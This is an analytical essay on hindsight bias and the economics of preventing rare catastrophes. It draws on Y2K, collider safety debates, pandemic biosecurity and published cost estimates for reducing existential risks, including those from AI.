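Voters may become more willing to support prevention if they learn about its benefits. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel, who found that opposition to preparedness spending comes from a lack of information about its advantages rather than a lack of experience with disasters. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, then the president's party, was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive because they could not rule out the influence of other differences between the counties.

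### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, people feared that banks, power grids and telephone networks would fail at midnight on December 31, 1999. The US Department of Commerce estimated the country's repair costs at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

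Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The website of the US Naval Observatory, which keeps official time, gave the year as 19100. Some faults did more harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Italy, Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little and also had few serious problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, and that it would have been better to leave most systems alone and repair those that failed. Defenders of the spending reply that some of these countries depended less on old computer systems, could buy software that foreign suppliers had already corrected and, having started late, could copy repairs that had worked elsewhere.

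A calm New Year fits both readings. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the bug was dangerous, meaning it would have caused a national crisis in a heavily computerised country that did nothing about it. This table uses invented probabilities to show how much each observation should change that person's mind.

| Observation | Chance of calm if the bug was dangerous | Chance of calm if it was minor | New belief that it was dangerous |
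|---|---|---|---|
| Calm in a country that repaired nearly everything | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| Calm in a similar country that repaired little | 20% | 99% | 17% |
| Calm in a country that repaired little but used fewer computers and imported corrected software | 70% | 99% | 41% |

The lack of serious failures in the United States is thus almost no evidence of whether the repairs were needed. The lack of serious failures in Italy is some evidence that they were wasteful. That evidence, and with it Quiggin's argument, is stronger the more similar Italy's computers were to America's and the less Italy benefited from other countries' repairs. Many small American businesses had also done little to prepare, but they used the same power grid and telephone network as everyone else. Because they avoided serious trouble, repairs to ordinary office computers were probably often unnecessary, but this doesn't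 suggest that the power companies could have skipped theirs.

Better evidence would come from the repairs. Before 2000, companies could test a copy of an unrepaired system by setting its clock forward. Records of these tests could show how many faults would have stopped payments or cut off electricity, and how many would only have printed the wrong date. Researchers could also compare organisations that had the same software but did different amounts of repair. Faults that were missed are also useful evidence, especially if someone recorded how long they took to fix. If a failed system could be running again within an hour, waiting for it to fail was probably cheaper than repairing it in advance.

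By the Hand formula, the American Y2K repairs were worth $100 billion if they removed a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, about a tenth of the country's yearly output at the time. We can't tell from the calm that followed whether the chance was 10% or 0.1%. The money was probably well spent on large banks and telephone networks, where a failure would have spread, and partly wasted on systems that few people would have missed for a day. Calling the whole effort a triumph or a hoax ignores the differences between these repairs.

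Hindsight bias makes it easier to believe that Y2K was a hoax. Whichever ending Fischhoff's students had read, they overestimated how likely it had been. Similarly, someone who knows that nothing went wrong at New Year 2000 will tend to think that nothing was ever likely to go wrong. Hindsight bias makes a railway look negligent after a bridge collapses, and it can also make a railway that repaired its bridges in time look wasteful.

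### From neglect to blame and back

These biases could combine into a cycle. Before a disaster, people spend too little on prevention. Afterwards, the danger looks obvious and the one measure that would have prevented it looks cheap, so they blame whoever failed to take it. They then try to prevent the same disaster from happening again, as regulators did by banning box-cutters after September 11, and lose interest as years pass without another disaster.

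The neglect of prevention before a disaster is best documented, at least for natural disasters in the United States. Blame afterwards for failing to prevent the disaster is harder to find outside experiments like the one about the drawbridge. Disaster damage had no detectable independent effect on the president's vote in the counties that Healy and Malhotra studied, although they cite earlier work by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels in which voters punished leaders for droughts and floods. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that after the Loma Prieta earthquake and after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics focused on the failure to help victims afterwards. Such criticism encourages the government to spend more on relief.

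Fear of blame may do little to encourage prevention. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official with a four-year term has a 96% chance of leaving office before it happens. Trout cites similar findings about company managers, who seldom stay in one post long enough to answer for a very rare accident.

Governments do sometimes spend narrowly on the last disaster, but less often than the story suggests. Preparedness money didn't measurably increase in counties that had suffered more damage. It does seem to follow disasters that the whole country watches. After September 11, the firefighting grants grew while other preparedness spending fell by two-thirds. The year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control, following a campaign that reminded them of Katrina. That was spending on the last disaster, but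 it wasn't foolish, because experts had called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" seven months before the hurricane.

Concern seems to fade after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The 2008 question allowed only one answer, so part of the drop comes from the wording, and some residents may have been satisfied with repairs already made.

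None of these studies followed the same people from one disaster to the next, so it is still conjecture that each stage causes the next or that hindsight bias drives the whole cycle. New Orleans is the closest to a complete example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government began a larger levee programme, which it planned to finish by 1978. It later postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit.

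## What changes when the catastrophe has never happened?

The officials who were still building New Orleans's levees when Katrina hit had already seen a hurricane flood the city, but nobody has seen human extinction. Hindsight bias is a mistake about known outcomes, so it can't directly distort how people judge an event that hasn't happened. It can still affect those judgments indirectly, through the lessons people draw from smaller disasters.

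### Weak tests

In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff argues that people use past events to test their beliefs about how the world works. When an event surprises them, they have a reason to revise the belief that made it seem unlikely. Hindsight bias removes the surprise, so the belief passes a test it should have failed. Fischhoff calls such tests "inordinately weak" in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in both his post and his chapter.

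Suppose a safety official believes that nine out of ten serious accidents come after a clear warning. She looks back at five accidents, only two of which had a warning that seemed clear at the time. If her belief were true, the chance of so few clear warnings would be less than 1%, so she should abandon it. But if hindsight makes the warnings before all five look clear, the record will seem to fit her belief, and she will expect a clear warning before the next accident too.

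Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, used an escape from an Oregon prison to illustrate the problem. The warden had given an overnight pass to Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer who had been a model prisoner. Bowles ran away, then kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Fischhoff thought such criticism could teach the warden only to refuse passes to prisoners who were obviously going to escape, which is useless advice if the escape wasn't obvious.

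The more useful lesson was that nobody could reliably predict how prisoners would behave on release. The prison could stop issuing passes, look for statistical signs of risk, or persuade the public to accept an occasional escape. Each would take more effort than replacing the warden. Fischhoff warned that people who find the past unsurprising may face many surprises in the future.

It is plausible but unproven that hindsight bias makes people expect clear warnings of new dangers. Fischhoff's main experiments didn't test this. The best evidence comes from his experiment with Slovic on overconfidence about future scientific trials. However, if hindsight bias is partly a by-product of useful learning, people might improve their beliefs while forgetting that they ever held different ones.

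### The missing evidence

A railway with many bridges can estimate how often cracked ones fall. Fischhoff suggested that banks and insurers owe much of their reputation for shrewdness to dealing with many similar cases. They price mortgages and life insurance using long statistical records, but he thought they handled unfamiliar decisions no better than anyone else.

For human extinction, there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Our survival is some evidence about the risk from old dangers. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and if natural events had a one in 100,000 chance of wiping them out each year, they would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long. But our long survival provides almost no evidence about the risk from a technology that is ten years old.

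Even for old dangers, past survival may be weak evidence of safety, because only survivors can look back. People on an extremely lucky planet would see much the same record of survival as people on a safe one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom applied this point to physics experiments in 2005.

An extinction would also allow no second attempt, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. NASA redesigned the shuttle's joints after losing Challenger, but Price (2023) notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that we can't plan safety checklists for novel risks by trial and error in the same way.

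No one would be left to assign blame, either. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, argues that the threat of damages can hardly deter an organisation from taking a small risk of a disaster this large. The pressure towards excessive precaution that Kamin and Rachlinski feared from the courts would therefore be missing, although smaller accidents involving the same technology could still create it.

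### Why speculative dangers look alike

Without past cases, people have to rely on theoretical arguments about how likely a disaster is. Ord and colleagues point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

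They give an example in which a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. The table applies the same two assumptions to other estimates.

| Chance of catastrophe in the report | Chance after allowing for a flawed argument |
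|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million billion | about 1 in a million |

The last two dangers differ a millionfold in the reports but end up looking equally serious. This is one reason to expect speculative dangers to fit Yudkowsky's economic premise that many other warnings looked just as bad.

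The first assumption is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

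The second assumption is much closer to a guess, and it should vary from danger to danger. A flawed argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world gives no reason to hold on to the pencil. Ord and colleagues reply to this example that, without a plausible mechanism, holding the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. Some dangers also have a physical record. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 100 million years. So only some of the dangers people can imagine look equally serious, though there is no agreed way to count them.

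### Two opposed conclusions

People can draw opposite lessons from this uncertainty. One is that effective caution costs far more than its advocates suppose, because guarding against the danger that turns out to be real means guarding against every danger that looks similar. This argument holds only if many dangers look about equally serious, most of them need a separate and expensive response, and there is no cheap way to tell which are real.

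The other lesson is that it is a mistake to wait for an obvious warning and a cheap late fix, because the warning may look obvious only to people who survive the catastrophe. This lesson applies only if no clear warning will come in time to act on, nobody can recover afterwards, and the expected loss is large enough to justify acting early, which may be expensive.

Both can be true, since the first is about how much the precautions cost in total and the second is about whether they are worth buying. Suppose there are 50 speculative dangers that could each kill all eight billion people, and each could be eliminated by its own $20 billion precaution. Guarding against all 50 would cost $1 trillion. If we value each life at $10 million and ignore future generations, extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. By the Hand formula, each precaution is worth buying if the danger it prevents has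 more than a one in four million chance of happening.

If each danger has a one in 10,000 chance, we should buy all 50 precautions, even though they cost 50 times as much as the single fix, but if each has a one in 100 million chance, we should buy none. We may not be able to tell from the evidence which situation we are in. In their example, Ord and colleagues reached a probability of one in a million, which would justify the spending. If either of the two probabilities they assumed were ten times lower, the spending would no longer be justified.

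The two conclusions conflict only if someone treats the high cost as enough reason not to act, or assumes that early action must be a bargain, and Yudkowsky does neither. Waiting can also be sensible if a danger can be detected well in advance. A telescope might find an approaching asteroid decades ahead, so it may be reasonable to pay for the telescope now and delay building anything to deflect an asteroid.

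### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but seems to have started a different scare, about strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of "strange matter", which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

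*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues including Wilczek, lists four conditions for such a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and very small lumps would have to last long enough to be dangerous. The stable form would also have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to produce it. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon without destroying it.

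Another group of physicists, led by Arnon Dar, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below one in 50 million. They called this limit "safe and stringent".

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), which he first circulated in 2000. He multiplied the one in 50 million risk by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Since people are normally averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone should seem at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number.

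The figure of 120 is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current physics was right, and he noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the possible flaws he had found did not affect the theoretical case for safety. He objected that physicists had presented the limits from the Moon and stars as enough reassurance on their own.

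The first version of the safety review described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed how the reviewers had come to think this. Under their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be practically zero (about e^−10,000). But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be only one. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving (e^−1), so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size.

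After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the reassuring descriptions. In their revised version, they write that they "do not attempt to decide" how much risk is acceptable.

### Kent's limit and what it would cost

Kent proposed a much stricter standard, based on British rules for storing radioactive waste. Those rules call for reducing the yearly chance of an accident that would typically kill about five people to less than one in a million. He calculated that being equally careful about six billion people would mean keeping the yearly chance of catastrophe far below one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵). Counting the lives of future generations would lower the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

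A yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁵ averages one death every 170,000 years. Kent acknowledged that stricter limits might "delay or preclude at least some interesting future experiments" and said that scientists would have to accept this. For RHIC, he suggested more theoretical work and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, which he thought could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper limit on the risk.

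However, delaying one collider has the cost of a single fix, while a general policy would apply the same limit to every activity for which someone could propose a plausible mechanism of catastrophe. Kent replied to the objection that this would make progress impossible by saying it was too early to worry until someone identified specific activities that his limit would stop. His reply has the same gap as Yudkowsky's, since Kent had no list of those activities and Yudkowsky had no list of the intelligence agencies' other fifty worries.

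Ord and colleagues' work suggests that the list could be long. A safety argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed can meet Kent's limit only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in a trillion even when the argument is flawed. Few arguments about a new technology could establish that. Jaffe and colleagues raised a similar difficulty when they wrote that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They answered that a disaster would require several independent theoretical arguments to be wrong at once.

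Kent also partly accepted the objection that he had ignored benefits. RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saved a vast number of lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. This is a serious problem for his limit, because a one in 10¹⁴ chance that an experiment would lead to a discovery that prevented extinction would outweigh a one in 10¹⁵ chance of causing it. But his point about the 120 deaths still holds, because he thought people would reject an experiment that was certain to kill 120 even after considering its benefits.

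Other replies were less persuasive. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Some people involved in the decisions at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent answered that an existing danger doesn't justify adding one that people could easily avoid.

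### Checking the safety argument

Ord and colleagues applied their reasoning to RHIC and to CERN's larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Dar's calculation needed about 30 steps. Even if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the calculation was supposed to put an upper limit on. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) likewise concludes that the upper limit on the LHC's risk comes mostly from the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

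For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. The experiment would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given such a flaw, was below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument.

The history of RHIC's safety case suggests that 0.15% may be less bold than they thought. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in it, because the physicists had ignored the fact that only survivors can look back on a safe record. After correcting the flaw, they calculated that the yearly risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion, which was lower than Dar's limit, so the mistake in the safety argument hadn't made its conclusion false. But one example can't show how often the danger turns out to be real, and nobody noticed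 the flaw until RHIC had been running for five years.

Independent arguments can reduce the problem. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes from the LHC would quickly evaporate. They added that long-lived black holes would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars or planets. Finally, they calculated that even stable, uncharged black holes either would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so the real chance is probably higher, but a second or third argument costs far less than cancelling a collider.

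Both colliders have since run for years without destroying the Earth. This doesn't show that Kent was wrong to ask for stricter limits. If the chance of disaster had been one in 100,000, the Earth would still have had a 99.999% chance of surviving.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Johnson describes the precautionary principle as the idea that it makes sense to act against a plausible threat before there is full proof that an activity causes harm. Strong versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that these versions forbid every option, because precautions create risks too. Banning a pesticide may reduce harvests, and delaying a drug may lead to the deaths of patients it would have saved. He thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of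 these risks and overlook others.

Sunstein proposed a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases in which nobody can assign meaningful probabilities and the worst outcome would be catastrophic. Under this principle, people should take precautions against that outcome, but choose the least expensive ones that work and consider the dangers those precautions create. The hardest cases are those in which the precaution could itself contribute to a catastrophe. It is also often unclear whether the principle applies. At Brookhaven, for example, the physicists believed they knew enough to rule out disaster, but their critics doubted it.

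Price's slogan, "Big bang, low bar", means that the larger the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. Taking a danger seriously can simply mean paying someone to investigate it, which is milder than a ban. Price accepts that giving weight to tiny probabilities might seem to prohibit almost anything, and says any practical answer has to rely on experts' judgment about which concerns are credible.

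Even people who want more caution disagree widely about how much. Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a species-threatening technology. In a population of eight billion, a one in 10 million risk of extinction means 800 expected deaths, more than the 120 that Kent considered clearly unacceptable.

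### Why people neglect unprecedented dangers

Posner, the judge who thought the 9/11 Commission expected too much foresight, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in the same year, 2004. In it, he argued that governments do too little about extreme dangers, including collider accidents. People struggle to think clearly about very small probabilities and events unlike any they have experienced, and many don't understand the science. Politicians with short terms gain little from reducing a remote risk, and each country would rather let others pay.

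The law professor Jonathan Wiener argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that people worry about dangers they can easily recall, so an unprecedented one attracts little concern. He also argued that people become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and that legal penalties can't deter someone whose mistake would destroy the courts that would impose them. His account suggests that experts may have to raise the alarm about the rarest dangers, whereas the public often worries more than experts do about familiar ones.

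The collider debate fits this only partly. A strangelet disaster had no precedent, yet newspapers covered the risk widely, perhaps because the end of the world makes a good story. Attention faded after the safety reviews appeared and, according to *The Black Hole Case*, did not return when Kent reported errors in them. Johnson thinks the government also applied a double standard. American regulators often consider acting against a private company when its activity has a one in a million chance of killing one person, but the Department of Energy judged the safety of its own collider.

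### Biotechnology and artificial intelligence

In 2011, two teams of scientists announced that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air. Such work might help people prepare for a natural pandemic, but an altered virus could escape and start one. In 2014, the American government paused funding for new experiments of this kind on influenza and two other respiratory diseases, and lifted the pause three years later. Some researchers objected that the pause had also held up work on vaccines and treatments, which is the sort of harm Sunstein had in mind.

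Unlike the collider scenarios, this danger has a partial base rate. Johnson cites a 2015 newspaper investigation that found hundreds of accidents, safety violations and near misses at American biological laboratories. Such records can help researchers estimate how often a virus might escape, but not how many people an altered virus would kill, because that depends on how well it spreads between humans.

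Price criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from artificial intelligence as fearmongering. He argues that wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so people who want to dismiss it need much stronger evidence. He also thinks the objection about tiny probabilities is irrelevant here, because some leading researchers put the chances of disaster far above tiny. But his argument doesn't establish how much anyone should spend or which precautions would work.

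Davies and Roy-Stang apply research on hindsight bias to AI safety in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (2025). They suggest policymakers may focus on harms that have already occurred, such as unfair decisions by algorithms, because those now look predictable, and prepare too little for unprecedented ones. They also think developers may judge a failed safety method too harshly in hindsight and give up on similar ideas that were worth trying.

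These predictions come from general psychology, and Davies and Roy-Stang propose experiments on how several of the biases they discuss affect judgments about AI. Other biases could make people overestimate the danger. For example, people who have just watched a film about killer robots may consider AI more threatening than the evidence warrants. Repeatedly hearing companies call their products safe may have the opposite effect.

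## What do published estimates say it would cost to reduce existential risks?

Several researchers have estimated what it would cost to make human extinction, or a disaster that kills billions, less likely. Their headline figures range from about $250 billion over a century to more than 15% of a country's income every year. Much of the gap arises because some researchers estimated the price of a programme and others estimated what safety would be worth.

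Deciding whether to buy a precaution takes three quantities. C is what the programme costs, R is how far it lowers the probability of the disaster, and R × L is what that reduction is worth, where L is the loss if the disaster happens. The programme is worth buying if

C < R × L.

This is the Hand formula applied to the part of the risk that the programme removes.

### Adding up a programme

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They list measures the American government could take over ten years to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). They start with the Biden administration's request for $88.2 billion over five years for biological defences, such as prototype vaccines and protective equipment, and double it to cover the decade. A network that monitors rivers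 and wastewater for new pathogens would add $122.4 billion. They also include $0.8 billion for enforcing the treaty against biological weapons and up to $10 billion each for reducing the risks from nuclear war and AI. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

The costs of the biological measures come from budgets and a published proposal, but the two $10 billion figures are guesses. The paper uses the risk estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, but it allots about 3% of the money to AI. The $400 billion total therefore covers a particular list of measures, and making all three dangers small could cost much more.

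*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) starts from a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. It calculates that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion, including maintenance and occasional upgrades.

Both sums are closer to the cost of a general policy than to the cost of a single fix. The buyer pays every year, whether or not an outbreak comes, and a health system that detects disease quickly helps against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. But neither team tried to price protection against every danger that looks equally serious, and Shulman and Thornley chose their three dangers partly because reducing them is especially cost-effective.

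Rounding the itemised total up to $400 billion leaves a margin of 25%, about the average cost overrun for roads. Even if the measures cost twice the itemised total, they would cost slightly less than $646 billion, Shulman and Thornley's main cautious estimate of the benefit. That doubled cost would exceed two of their lower estimates, about $517 billion if only Americans alive today count and about $412 billion if a year of healthy life is worth $100,000. The comparison depends even more on the assumption about how well the measures would work.

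### How much risk would the money remove?

The American government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017. Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative study of how much this spending had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic, so anyone proposing a new programme has to rely heavily on judgment.

Shulman and Thornley assume that their programme would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To illustrate this, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The illustration isn't evidence for the claim. Using Ord's estimates, they put the total risk over the decade at about 1.85%, so the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of it.

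In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, or more than half of humanity. A programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. The benefit is then $646 billion, without counting foreigners or anyone born after the decade ends. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. At the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, that cut would be worth $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the programme's cost.

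The table extends their two calculations to programmes that remove less risk.

| Risk removed over the decade | Worth at $7 million per life, 7% discount | Worth at $11.8 million per life, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (their best guess) | $3.23 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.1 points (their cautious assumption) | $646 billion | $1.61 trillion |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | $805 billion |
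| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $161 billion |

If the programme is a tenth as effective as their cautious assumption, it isn't worth $400 billion in either column. If it is a tenth as effective as their best guess, it is worth that much only with the higher value of life and lower discount rate. The same is true if Ord's estimates of the risk are ten times too high, because removing a twentieth of the risk would then save a tenth as many lives. On all but their most cautious figures, the whole programme would therefore still be worth buying at twice its itemised cost. It might not be if they overestimated its effectiveness tenfold, and no record of past cases rules out an error that large.

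They have a stronger argument for the biological measures, which would cost about $30 billion a year. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, a 1% chance each year, so lowering the chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. This argument relies on a base rate, though one based on few cases, rather than on anyone's forecast of an unprecedented disaster. But the benefit barely exceeds the cost. If the measures lowered the chance only to 0.98%, they would be worth $3.2 billion a year.

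Yudkowsky's argument threatens the programme only if the extra dangers divide up a fixed amount of risk instead of adding to it. If there were ten equally plausible dangers, each needing its own $400 billion programme, the government would spend $4 trillion, which is a little over 1% of American output when spread over a decade. If each programme removed 0.1 percentage points of risk, the benefit would be $6.46 trillion on the cautious values, and the ratio of benefit to cost would be the same as for a single programme. If all ten together removed only 0.1 points, the benefit would be $646 billion.

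The benefits of different programmes can also overlap. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, but both together would reduce it by 0.75 points rather than 1. Adding up separate estimates for many such measures will therefore overstate their combined effect.

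Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons by only 1%, because whoever made such a weapon would probably design it to defeat medicine. They make three rough estimates of the risk. The first comes from a survey at a 2008 conference. For the second, they multiply the chance of a pandemic from risky laboratory research by one in 10,000, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". For the third, they extend the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than five billion people. They then divide the $250 billion by the number of years of life it would save on average.

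| Basis of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life, counting future generations fully | Cost with a 5% discount rate | Discounted cost if the programme is a tenth as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 | $13,000 to $520,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million | $3.3 million to $160 million |
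| Past wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 | $1.9 million to $5 million |

Rich countries commonly pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. For people who count future generations fully, the programme is good value in every row, even if it were a tenth as effective, because they assume that extinction would destroy about 10¹⁶ years of life, roughly what ten billion people would live through in 1.6 million years. For people who discount the future at 5%, the programme is worthwhile only on the survey's estimate, and might not be even then if it were a tenth as effective.

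The table overstates the cost of preventing extinction in one way, because it counts the entire $250 billion toward that goal. The World Bank expected the same improvements to prevent at least 20% of pandemics, most of which would be natural and far smaller. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend funding more research on the risks before anyone commits large sums.

### What safety would be worth

Some economists have estimated what removing a risk would be worth, but not the cost of any programme that could remove it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare two futures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In the first, advanced AI may wipe out humanity. In the second, it is certain to bring abundance, but people give up a share of their consumption every year for ever. They find it would be worth giving up at least 10%, even on the very low estimates of risk they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

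Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. That may be true, but their figure of 10% of consumption is the value of eliminating the risk completely, which nobody offers. If available research could remove a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth roughly 0.1% of consumption. They put current spending close to zero, so there could still be a shortfall, though a much smaller one than the 10% suggests.

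In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) allows for safety work that is only partly effective. He starts from the fact that US agencies typically value a life at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

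In his model, humanity faces a single risk of extinction from AI at the end of a period of about ten years. If people spend x on safety, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how quickly that share falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that δ₀ is 1%, that half of it is removable, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. In the model, the best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

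Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of output a year, and in a third of the runs it was zero. He chose the ranges himself, so the share of runs in which the recommended amount was above zero isn't the probability that spending is right. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He considers spending at least 1% of output justified in most cases, which would be more than $310 billion a year.

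The main result also seems too high given the model's inputs. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's output. But spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's output and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to include the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one of those years.

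The same problem shows up in his test for whether to spend anything at all. Spending is worthwhile if

ξ × T × W > 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove (0.5), T is the number of years (10), and W is the worth of removing all of it, in years of output (0.6). This gives 3, so the model recommends spending. But if the cost also runs for ten years, T should drop out, which leaves 0.3. A country that spent a whole year's output would be buying half of something worth 60% of a year's output, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

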